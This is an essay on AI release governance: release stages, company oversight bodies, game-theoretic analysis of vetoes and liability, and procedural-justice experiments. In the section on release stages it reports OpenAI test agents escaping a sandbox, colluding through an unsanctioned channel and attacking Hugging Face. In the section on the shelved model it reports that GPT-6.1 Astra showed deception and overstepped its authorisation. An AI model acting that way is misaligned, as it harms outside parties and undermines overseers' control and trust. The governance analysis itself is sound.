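# Should affected parties have a formal right to decide how AI systems are released?

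## How AI systems are released and who decides now

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the product built on it, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. A small number of companies make these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Releasing a system means making it available to people outside the team that built it, in forms ranging from a trial with a few selected users to a file that anyone can download. The developer mostly decides when and how to release it. Everyone else, including people who never use the system but may be harmed by how others use it, depends on rules about what happens if something goes wrong, such as lawsuits, fines and mandatory incident reports. Some critics think outsiders should also have a formal right to a say in the release decision. The effect of such a right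 would depend on how companies release systems now.

### The stages of a release

Companies rarely release a system in one step. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, available through a cloud service or API (a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. One system can have several levels of access at once. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) gives the example of a company that gives a government safety institute access to the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), lets trusted researchers train the model further through an API, and offers the public a chat window.

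Before releasing a new model, a company first decides whether its own staff can work with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three phases: research, in which the model runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment); internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next phase.

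An AI system can have affected parties before anyone outside the company has access to it. These are people or groups whose interests a decision may change, whether or not they use the system. This makes it hard to regard everything before external deployment as the company's private affair. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The public had no access to the versions involved. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel, and around 700 took part in the attack. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared such cases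 to a new aeroplane that falls from the sky on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers.

The next stage is limited release, to selected users or with some capabilities withheld, followed by general access through an app or an API. In both cases the model usually runs on computers that the developer controls, and users only send it requests, so the developer can reverse a release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of customers on a hosted API because the developer can then update or shut down every running instance with little disruption if a problem appears. The developer can also tighten a filter or narrow access to a group it trusts.

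A developer cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, copy it and pass it on. The developer can take down its own download page or change the licence for the next version, but existing copies remain. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that a bad decision to publish in one country therefore creates a risk in every country, indefinitely, and that the developer and the authorities lose sight of who uses the model and for what. The usual advice is therefore to offer the model through an API first and to publish the weights, if at all, only once the developer is confident that little risk remains.

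The last kind of decision is to restrict or withdraw a system that people already use. Kembery and Reed distinguish "roll-forward" and "roll-back" decisions and want companies to write down the conditions for each in advance. A roll-back ends future use but doesn't retrieve the code, stolen passwords or instructions that someone has already obtained, so even a hosted release is only partly reversible. A withdrawal that is easy for the company may also be hard on other people. Kembery and Reed warn that it can harm users who relied on the system, and Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider how to help them.

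### Who decides inside a company

In 2024 Kembery and Reed called companies' decisions about access "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical support". They noted, for instance, that OpenAI's safety policy at the time included restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. They also noted that a form of access that brings in more customers may be attractive to a company even if it helps malicious users.

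Companies have since put more of their policies in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. A typical policy names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help with building a biological weapon, and commits the company to safeguards once tests show that a model has them. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the policies, but not in those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA. All twelve included provisions for revising the policy.

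Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy of April 2025, a staff Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. The company's leadership makes the final decision to deploy. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, is above both. The foundation controls the business. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may" go to the advisory group for review and come under the committee's oversight, which leaves unclear whether every release must go through either body.

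Accounts differ on how much power the committee has over a release. When OpenAI reorganised it in 2024, The Decoder reported that it could delay a release "along with the full board". In October 2025 the committee became part of an agreement between OpenAI and two states. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced that state's Statement of No Objection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), citing the attorney general's statement, reported that the committee would have the power to stop the release of a new product. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was more cautious in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*,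 saying that its members can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

A body that can stop a release holds a veto, which is a right to block a proposal but not to choose what happens instead. A body that can request a delay holds a veto only if the company has to comply. Not For Private Gain interprets the agreements as giving the committee a right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but notes that OpenAI has published neither the contract language nor its interpretation of "safety and security". Outsiders can't determine whether the committee holds a veto without those texts.

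There is a little evidence of how this works in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer in 2025 that nonprofit control was "illusory", since nobody had ever seen the nonprofit impose its values on the business. Kolter partly countered this when he later testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, its questions had slowed other releases too, and the company had not pushed back. This shows that OpenAI listens to the committee, but not what happens when the company badly wants to go ahead with a release.

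The committee's position is also weaker than its title suggests. Its four members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to supporting its oversight. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the business he oversees, although the agreements required a second such director within a year. People outside OpenAI do not know whether it told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures that led up to the Hugging Face break-in.

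Anthropic divides the work differently. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided on deployment. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees elect part of the board of directors, and in time a majority. This may give them considerable power over the company's course, since directors can replace a chief executive, but it gives them no vote on whether a particular model is released.

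### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a decision against release under these arrangements. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 as part of ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but confirmed on 28 September that it had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model was less prone to lazy work than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception in internal tests than the previous one.

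By the available accounts this was a good decision, though it came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its developer conference, and some users announced that they would move to Anthropic. OpenAI alone ran the tests, set the bar and judged that the model had missed it. It will also decide whether the model is cancelled or only delayed. The press wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model, but OpenAI wrote in November of "holding back" models when it needs more time, and it intends to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model.

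Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but objects that the company should not be the one deciding. He cites its record of securing its models and disclosing incidents, but his better argument applies to any developer. When one company holds back, its restraint doesn't bind its rivals, and they have every reason to take advantage of it, especially if they are behind. A reader replied under the article that only a system's creator can decide not to release it, which fairly describes the position Jackson wants to change.

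### Why a company's promise gives nobody else a right

A company can withdraw promises that outsiders rely on. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

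A company that makes a pledge to itself can drop it whenever it likes, because no one else has to agree. Under the previous version of Anthropic's policy, the board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Consultation gave the Trust voice, meaning an opportunity to be heard without power over the result. Users, governments and the public had no formal say, and nobody outside the company could insist that it keep the pledge. The pledge was still useful while it lasted, since it told people what to expect and gave critics a standard to hold the company to. Kembery and Reed favour advance commitments partly because they make compliance more likely.

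Two arrangements go somewhat further. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face penalties, but each company still chooses what its framework promises. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI wrote a separate, weaker framework for this purpose in May 2026, which omits its older policy's commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. The restructuring agreements are stronger in one respect, because OpenAI made those promises to two states. For example, it must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance. However, the agreements secure the committee's place in the company and give the states no part in the release decision.

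### Outcome rules, decision rights and who might hold them

Suppose a developer plans to release a system that is very good at finding flaws in software, and a city's water company runs old software full of them. An outcome rule attaches consequences to the results of the release. For example, if criminals use the system to shut down the pumps, the water company can sue for damages. A decision right is a recognised power to determine, block, delay or narrow the release decision beforehand. With such a right, the water company, or a body acting for it, could make the developer wait until the company had repaired its software, or restrict the system to security firms in the meantime. An outcome rule leaves the decision to the developer, although the prospect of damages may well persuade it to wait.

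Most of the powers outsiders have used so far are of the first kind. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The main candidates for a decision right are affected parties, auditors and governments. Affected parties, like the water company, have the most obvious claim because they bear the harm, but they are numerous and scattered, and few of them can judge a model's test results. Auditors, outside bodies that examine a developer's systems and practices and report on them, can judge the results. OpenAI has agreed to let four of them into its laboratories, but access to evidence does not in itself give them power over a release. Governments can claim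 to act for everyone and have the means to enforce a refusal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the established schemes for staged release, including Solaiman's gradient, are all decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers of access instead. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety, and calls for government, academia and civil society to help set the level of risk at which a company must refuse release.

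A formal right to decide how AI systems are released has to specify who holds it, whether they can approve, refuse, delay or restrict a release, and at which stage. A right to delay may be enough for a hosted system, which the developer can still withdraw, but a right to refuse the release of a model's weights is useless once they have been published. Almost all the proposals concern refusal, yet some people lose when a system stays closed. Kembery and colleagues mention speakers of languages that a model handles badly, who need enough access to improve it, and safety researchers who can't study a model they can't reach. These groups would need a right to approve a release, because a veto wouldn't help them.

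## What a decision right is, described as a game form

Game theorists call the rules of a decision, considered separately from what anybody wants out of it, a game form. A game form lists the players, the actions open to each of them, what each player knows when acting, and an outcome function, which gives the result for every combination of actions. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding system has to submit its release plan to a reviewer who acts for the water company and others like it. The developer proposes a plan, the reviewer reads it and answers yes or no, and after a no the system stays unreleased. Those rules are a complete game form, though they leave out how much money the developer hopes to make and how badly the reviewer wants to protect the pumps.

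*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) defines a game form as a set N of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set A of possible results, and a function g that assigns a result in A to every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for whatever situation the player may face, so the strategies available to a player depend on what the player will know when acting. A reviewer who reads the proposal can plan to accept a limited release and refuse a full one, while a reviewer who has to answer without reading it can only plan to say yes or no.

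A game form becomes a game once the players have preferences over the results, so one game form can produce very different games. In an example that Peleg takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, two people each choose between wearing a white shirt and a blue one. If one wants the colours to match and the other wants them to differ, they are playing matching pennies, in which one of them always wishes they had chosen the other shirt. With other preferences they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they could have been. A law about AI releases can fix the game form, but the game will change with every model because the commercial stakes and the dangers change.

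Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired result to rules that would produce it. A mechanism is a game form that a designer chooses in the hope that players who follow their own preferences will arrive at that result. Legislators who write a release procedure are designers, and they usually must choose the rules before they know what is at stake in any particular release.

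### What each player can guarantee

A player has power in a game form, technically called effectivity, if it can keep the result within certain limits whatever the others do. A group S is effective for a set of results B if its members have a joint strategy s that keeps the result g(s, t) in B for every combination of strategies t the remaining players might choose. The effectivity function lists, for each group, all the sets of results for which the group is effective.

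Take three possible results: full release (F), limited release (L) and hold (H), which means no release. A developer that decides alone is effective for {F}, for {L} and for {H}, so it can choose any of them. A player with a veto over full release is effective for {L, H}. It can prevent F, but it can't choose between L and H.

Someone who may only comment is effective only for the full set {F, L, H}, and so has no power over the outcome. *Purely procedural preferences* (Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen, 2019) describes an experiment on dividing money that included such a case. In one procedure, the first player chose the division and the second could record agreement or disagreement. Formally, the second player had a voice but no decision right, because neither of their two actions could affect the division. Peleg notes that some theorists treat the mere availability of strategies as a right. For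 release decisions, effectivity is the more useful test, since otherwise a public comment period would count as a share in the decision.

Effectivity also shows which rights can coexist. Peleg proves that a game form exists for a proposed distribution of power if and only if two conditions hold. First, a group that can guarantee a result in some set must also be able to guarantee a result in any larger set that contains that set. Second, if two groups have no members in common, and one can guarantee a result in B₁ and the other a result in B₂, together they must be able to guarantee a result that is in both.

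Suppose a law gave safety researchers a right to at least a limited release, which would let them guarantee {F, L}, and gave the water company a right to block a full release, which would let it guarantee {L, H}. These rights are compatible, because if both holders use them the result is L, whatever the developer wants. But if the researchers had a right to F and the water company a right to H, no procedure could contain both rights, because they would have no result in common. So people who want a right to obtain access and people who want a right to refuse it can both have one, provided that neither right is absolute.

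Dowding and van Hees (2003) argue in *The Construction of Rights* that philosophers ask too much when they require all rights to be exercisable together, because people would then have almost no rights. This may be correct about moral rights in general, but the requirement is modest for a release procedure, since a legislature can't sensibly give two officials the last word on the same question.

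### How rights came to be described this way

The economist Amartya Sen originally described rights in terms of preferences. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), he asked what follows if each person has the final say over at least one private matter. On his definition, a person has a right only if their preference decides between some pair of social states that differ in something private to them. If they prefer the first, society must not choose the second whenever the first is available.

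Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, use a version of Sen's example to explain the problem. There is one copy of a book, which an enthusiast, a critic or nobody can read. The enthusiast would most like the critic to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it. The critic would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the enthusiast have it. The enthusiast's right rules out "nobody reads it", because the enthusiast prefers reading it to leaving it unread. The critic's right rules out "the critic reads it", because the critic prefers leaving it unread. Only "the enthusiast reads it" remains, yet both of them would rather the critic read it. Sen proved that no rule for social choice can always respect even these minimal rights for two people and also always respect a preference that everybody shares.

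Gibbard found in 1974 that rights of this kind can conflict with each other even without a unanimity requirement. In his example, two people each choose a white or blue shirt, and each person's preference is decisive over the colour of their own. The first person wants the colours to differ, and the second wants them to match. The first person's right rules out both matching combinations, since the first would rather wear the other colour. The second person's right rules out the two differing combinations for the same reason, so no combination is left for society to choose.

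Robert Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't rank social states. People who exercise their rights fix certain features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining options. On this view, the second person in Gibbard's example has a right to put on a blue shirt but no right to have the two shirts match. The economist Kotaro Suzumura traces the later game-theoretic accounts of rights to this reply. Peter Gärdenfors formalized the idea in 1981, defining a right as a group's ability to restrict the social state to a certain set, which is essentially effectivity. Robert Sugden developed a similar account in terms of procedures.

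Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) then used the shirt example against Sen's definition. Neither person knows the other's tastes, so each cautiously picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad, and both end up in white. The second person would have preferred to wear blue while the other wore white, so on Sen's definition society may have violated a right. But the second person chose freely, so it is hard to see who violated it. Pattanaik and Xu suggest that Sen had in mind a planner who collects everyone's preferences and then picks a result, as someone must when there is only one copy of a book. People who choose their own clothes or religion do so without such a planner.

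Sen replied that people also care which result a right secures. An example from Peleg illustrates this, although he uses it for another purpose. Workers share an office under a rule that nobody smokes in the presence of a non-smoker, so a single non-smoker is effective for clear air. The non-smoker wants clear air, and a rule that offered more ways to object but left the room full of smoke would be a poor substitute. Sen also complained that the procedural account is inflexible, because it rules out a small violation of one right even to prevent a larger violation of another. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, answers that ruling this out makes sense if rights matter because they are terms that people could agree to live under.

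A release procedure has to satisfy concerns about both the result and how it was decided. The water company wants its pumps to keep running, and having correctly exercised a right would be little comfort if they stopped. But it can also object to a developer that took the risk without asking, even if nothing went wrong. In *Individual Rights and Social Evaluations*, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) offer a way to consider both by evaluating pairs, each made up of a result and the mechanism that led to it. The same limited release could then be better or worse depending on who had the power to decide on it.

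### One release plan under three procedures

The flaw-finding system can serve as an example. A full release makes it available to the public, including criminals. A limited release gives only security firms access, and they then find and repair flaws in software, including the water company's. The payoffs below are invented and measure how good each result is for each player compared with no release.

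| Result | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full release (F) | 10 | −8 |
| Limited release (L) | 6 | 3 |
| Hold (H) | 0 | 0 |

If the developer decides alone, it chooses F, because 10 is more than 6. The people the reviewer acts for lose 8.

In the next game, the reviewer has a veto but must answer without seeing the proposal. This could happen if a regulator had to approve "the next model" before the developer had settled who would get access, or if the application left out the terms of access. The developer can propose F or L, or hold the system back itself, and a refusal leads to H. If there is any chance that the reviewer will approve, the developer does best by proposing F. The reviewer therefore expects F and refuses, since it gets 0 from H and −8 from F, and the result is H. Both players would have preferred L, but a promise to propose L wouldn't help, because the reviewer can't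 check it and the developer would gain 4 by breaking it.

Some risk of this kind remains in any procedure with overlapping vetoes. Peleg shows that if two players can each veto the same result, then for some preferences they can settle on a result that is worse for everyone than another. Here the developer can prevent L by not proposing it, and the reviewer can prevent it by refusing. Sen's conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences can therefore still arise when rights are described as game forms.

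In the final version of the game, the reviewer sees the proposal before it answers. Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, from the last move to the first. The reviewer would refuse F, since accepting would leave it 8 worse off, but would accept L and gain 3. The developer foresees both answers, so it proposes L, which gets it 6, rather than F, which would get it nothing. This is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Covering those unreached points excludes empty threats. The reviewer could announce that it will refuse everything, but it would have no reason to refuse once the developer had proposed a limited release.

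A veto used after seeing the proposal and a veto used without seeing it lead to different results, but they have the same effectivity function. Under either procedure, the reviewer can guarantee H by refusing, and the developer can guarantee it by holding back. Each can therefore guarantee any set of results that contains H, and no other set, because the other party can always force H. Together they can bring about any of the three results. A law that specified only what each party could guarantee would not distinguish the two vetoes.

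This is because effectivity captures which outcomes a player can rule out, but not what it must give up to do so. Without seeing the proposal, the reviewer can already prevent F, but only by refusing L as well. If it sees the proposal, it can refuse F and still allow L.

In other procedures, information does change what a player can guarantee. Peleg points out that the second person in Gibbard's example can guarantee that the colours match if they see the first one's shirt before dressing, which was impossible when the two chose simultaneously. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, distinguishes three dimensions of a right (protocol, autonomy and power) and finds that the effectivity function captures everything relevant about rights only under a particular condition. A statute on releases should therefore describe the sequence of moves and the evidence the reviewer receives,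 as well as the reviewer's power to refuse.

Counting strategies does distinguish the two kinds of veto. Chlaß and colleagues, who used both kinds in their experiments on procedural preferences, propose the number of a player's strategies as one measure of its decision rights. A reviewer who can't see the proposal has two strategies, yes and no, while one who can see it has four, because it can answer yes or no to F and L separately. The measure is crude, since a reviewer who could say no in ten languages would have more strategies but no more power. Chlaß and colleagues accept that a new option should count only if someone could have a reason to prefer it.

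In this example, the developer gains 6 and the reviewer only 3 when the reviewer sees the proposal. A developer therefore has its own reasons to open its files if it faces a suspicious reviewer with a real veto, but not if it decides alone.

### The same release under liability

An outcome rule can lead to the same limited release without giving anyone else a part in the decision. If the developer again decides alone but must pay for the full harm of 8 when it chooses a full release (F), its payoff from F falls to 10 − 8 = 2. A limited release (L) still brings it 6, so it chooses L. The reviewer, or the people it acts for, gets 3, the same as when the reviewer can veto the proposal after seeing it.

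Suppose instead that the law caps the payment at 3. The developer gets 10 − 3 = 7 from a full release and 6 from a limited one, so it chooses F. The victims lose 8 and receive 3, which leaves them 5 worse off than with no release. With these numbers, liability changes the developer's choice only if it expects to pay more than 4, the extra profit from a full release.

The expected payment can fall short even without a cap in the statute. If victims sue successfully with probability p, a full release is worth 10 − 8p to the developer, which is less than 6 only if p is greater than one half. Victims of a cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used this system and that it made a difference, so p could plausibly be below one half. Bankruptcy can also limit the payment, since a developer that owns only enough to pay 3 is in the same position as one whose liability the law caps at 3.

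The comparison can also favour liability. Suppose a full release were worth 20 to the developer instead of 10, perhaps because many businesses would use the system to repair their own software. Under full liability the developer would choose F, pay the 8 and keep 12. The two players together would have 12, compared with 9 from a limited release. A reviewer with a veto would still refuse F, because it would still lose 8. The developer could try to pay the reviewer 8 for its consent, which would lead to the same result as liability. This payment would be compensation if it went to the water company, but a bribe if the reviewer kept it.

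The example shows that a decision right isn't always necessary to protect the affected parties, and that a liability rule with a low cap can fail to protect them. It assumes that both players know all the payoffs and meet only once, and that the reviewer has the same interests as the people it acts for. It also assumes that review costs nothing and takes no time, and that the developer can't pass off a full release as a limited one. For liability, it assumes that a court can identify the harm and put a price on it, and that money can make up for it. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for some of the harms that people fear from frontier systems, because money can't compensate people who have died.

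The assumption that the reviewer understands what it sees is almost as demanding. If the reviewer depends on the developer for test results, the developer may control much of the decision even though the reviewer has the formal right to make it. Economists describe this as the difference between formal and real authority.

### Kinds of decision right

The proposals for sharing the release decision differ mainly in which moves they would give outsiders. A right to propose lets its holder control which options are considered. To show the effect, add a fourth result to the example, a release to a few dozen public utilities only (U), which is worth 2 to the developer and 5 to the reviewer. If the developer proposes and the reviewer answers, the result is still L, because the reviewer would accept it and the developer prefers it. If the reviewer proposes and the developer can only accept or hold,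 the reviewer proposes U, and the developer accepts because 2 is better than nothing. Either side can prevent a release under both procedures, but the side that proposes gets the version it likes best among those the other will accept.

The strength of a veto depends on what happens after a refusal. In the example, a refusal leads to H, so the developer is willing to concede a lot to avoid it. If a refusal only sent the decision back to the developer's own board, the developer would have no reason to propose anything other than F.

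A right to set conditions lies between a right to veto and a right to propose. The holder can't start the process, but once the developer has asked for approval, the holder can answer "yes, if you restrict access to public utilities". With the payoffs above, a reviewer with this right gets U even though the developer proposed F. Officials who have a veto often acquire this power in practice, because a developer that expects a refusal will ask what would change their minds.

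A right to delay stops a release for a fixed time, after which a default takes effect. Each result has to include its date, because a full release today and a full release in three months are different results for a water company with old software. Suppose the reviewer can delay F for three months but can't prevent it. If the developer would lose more than 4 from the delay, for example because a rival would get to market first, it will prefer an immediate limited release, and the right to delay works as well as a veto. If it would lose less than 4, it will wait and then release everything. The water company still gains three months for repairs, which may be enough.

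The default also determines who is worse off when the holder does nothing. If a release goes ahead when the reviewer doesn't answer, an understaffed reviewer loses its right whenever it misses a deadline. If the release is held instead, the reviewer's lack of staff delays the developer. In theory, the reviewer can guarantee the same results under either default, provided it always answers in time.

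A right to appeal adds another player. If a tribunal can overturn the reviewer's refusals, the reviewer is no longer effective for {H} alone, but the reviewer and the tribunal together are. If only the developer can appeal, the tribunal will correct mistaken refusals but never see mistaken approvals, so the water company would need its own right to appeal an approval.

A person with a right to ask a court to stop a release can't guarantee any outcome alone. This resembles another of Gibbard's examples, in which Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. In Peleg's analysis, Angelina can guarantee that she stays single and Edwin can guarantee that he doesn't marry her, but only the two of them together can guarantee their marriage. Similarly, an applicant can't stop a release unless the court agrees, and the court usually can't act until somebody applies. The right is still worth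 having, because without it the court would never hear the case. Its value depends on who has standing to apply, how quickly the court acts, and whether the release stays on hold in the meantime. *Individual Rights and Legal Validity* (1996) argues that an analysis of rights should take account of the whole legal system.

All these rights also depend on what the other players may do in response. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of an employee who has a right to choose her religion and an employer who fires her for her choice. The right forbids the employer to fire her because of her religion, but not for other reasons. Pattanaik and Xu suggest writing this into the rules by forbidding any plan that makes her dismissal depend on her choice. The employer may still plan to keep her, or to dismiss her, whatever she chooses. An auditor whom the developer pays is in a similar position if it would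 lose the next contract by saying no. A fixed term of appointment would deal with most of the problem, and nobody would have to prove the developer's motives.

Fear of retaliation can defeat a right even if the retaliation never happens. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law allows women in an orthodox society to go out unescorted, and a husband intends to punish his wife if she does. They argue that if she stays at home but would have done so anyway, he hasn't violated her right, although he stands ready to. If she stays at home only because she fears him, he has violated it, even though an observer would see the same thing in both cases. Likewise, an auditor that has never refused a release may have found every plan acceptable, or it may have been afraid to lose its client, and its record of approvals would look the same.

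## Whether a fair procedure matters apart from its result

In the example of the flaw-finding system, full liability and a veto used after seeing the proposal both led to a limited release, and the water company did equally well under either. If only the result matters, the company has no reason to prefer the veto. But under liability the developer decided alone, and many people would think the company had lost something by having no part in the decision. Philosophers have argued about whether this is a real loss, and since the 1970s psychologists and economists have run experiments on whether people treat it as one.

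### Which kind of procedure a release decision is

John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is certain to reach it. In Rawls's example, a group wants to divide a cake equally. If the person cutting the cake has to take the last slice, they will make the slices equal, because the others would leave them the smallest.

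In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for a fair outcome, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, yet a court that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no such standard, and the outcome is fair if a fair procedure was actually followed. For example, if people actually gamble freely and on fair terms, any resulting distribution of the money is fair.

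A release decision mostly resembles a criminal trial, because a fair procedure can still reach the wrong result. Whether criminals will use the system to cause harm doesn't depend on who approved its release, and no test beforehand can settle the question for certain. So giving everyone a fair say isn't enough to justify a release procedure, just as a jury's vote isn't enough to justify a wrongful conviction. It also matters how often the procedure leads to harmful releases or needless refusals.

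A developer that must pay for all the harm its AI system causes has a reason to release it carefully, just as a person who cuts a cake and gets the last slice has a reason to cut evenly. Liability is meant to create this incentive, but it fails if the developer can't pay or the victims can't prove their case.

Some parts of a release are closer to gambling. Suppose a limited release has room for twenty utilities, and a hundred with equally good claims apply. A fair lottery makes the result fair, whoever wins. Disagreements about how much risk to accept for a given benefit fall in between, because two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to go ahead. A fair procedure matters more in these disagreements, although most people would still reject some results of a fair vote, such as one that sacrificed a small town to make everyone else's software slightly better.

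People may value even an imperfect procedure for more than its accuracy. A defendant still has a right to speak when the evidence of guilt is overwhelming. This may be because the right prevents mistakes in other cases, or because it would be wrong to convict anyone without hearing them.

### Having a say without the power to decide

In *Procedural Justice* (1975), the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control a party to a dispute may have. Process control is control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker, and decision control is control over the verdict. In an adversarial trial, each side chooses its own witnesses and arguments, but the judge decides. Participants in simulated disputes generally thought this fairer, even when they lost, than a procedure in which the court's own investigator gathered the evidence. A developer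 that consults the public before a release gives people a little process control and no decision control.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control mainly because it could get them a better result. The psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by letting some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Students who commented afterwards, when they could no longer change the target, still thought the procedure fairer than those who never commented did, but less fair than those who commented beforehand did. So people seem to value being heard partly because it can affect the result and partly for its own sake.

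*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) repeats a story from Lind and his colleague Tom Tyler about a woman whose traffic case the court dismissed. She got the best possible result but left angry because the judge had never listened to the evidence she had prepared. Many other people told the researchers they had felt the same way.

Some psychologists doubt that people care about fair procedures independently of results. According to Chlaß and colleagues, Russell Cropanzano and Maureen Ambrose reviewed decades of research and concluded in 2001 that judgements about fair procedures derive in some sense from expectations about outcomes. Someone who gets a hearing today may expect to do better next time. In most experiments, giving people a say also changes what they can expect to receive, so it's hard to tell whether they care about having a say or about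 what they receive.

These findings also complicate the case for giving affected parties a right to decide. If people feel better after speaking to someone who has already decided, a developer could hold hearings before every release, change nothing, and leave the public more content. The experiments would explain why the hearings had that effect, but would hardly justify them. Feeling fairly treated is some evidence of fair treatment, but people can be mistaken, especially if they don't know when the decision was made.

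### Choosing between procedures that lead to the same result

Chlaß and colleagues designed their experiment to separate people's preferences for a procedure from their preferences for its results. A proposer divides 200 units, worth 6 euros, either equally or with 20 for the proposer and 180 for the responder. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the division. In the yes-no game, the responder accepts or refuses without seeing the division, and in the ultimatum game, the responder sees it first. If the responder refuses in either of these two games, both players get nothing.

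Of the 352 University of Jena students who took part, 186 compared the ultimatum game with the yes-no game, and 166 compared it with the dictator game. Each student first made choices in both roles under both procedures. After the computer assigned their roles, students said whether they preferred one of the procedures. Both were equally likely to be used, but a student could offer to pay 5 units (15 cents) to make the preferred one certain. The computer picked one student from each pair, and only that student's offer took effect and was charged.

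To hold the results constant, the researchers asked what the students expected the other players to do. They focused on 140 students who made the same choices in both procedures and expected the other players to do the same. The proposers offered the equal division and expected every responder to accept. The responders accepted everything and expected every proposer to divide equally. They could therefore all expect 100 units under either procedure. A theory that explains behaviour by self-interest, dislike of unequal results or a wish to repay kindness predicts that they would have no preference between the two procedures.

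Yet 83 of the 140 (59 per cent) stated a preference, and 30 (21 per cent) offered to pay for it.

| Procedures and role | Students | Preferred the dictator or yes-no game | Preferred the ultimatum game | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator or ultimatum, proposers | 35 | 28 | 1 | 6 |
| Dictator or ultimatum, responders | 25 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Yes-no or ultimatum, proposers | 42 | 18 | 4 | 20 |
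| Yes-no or ultimatum, responders | 38 | 9 | 13 | 16 |

The most popular choice in the experiment was to remove the responder's veto. Of the 60 students in this group who compared the dictator and ultimatum games, 35 preferred the dictator game and 15 offered to pay for it. Chlaß and colleagues conclude that people remove a veto if they expect it can't change the payoffs and they can still voice an opinion without it. This seems to count against the idea that people value decision rights for their own sake.

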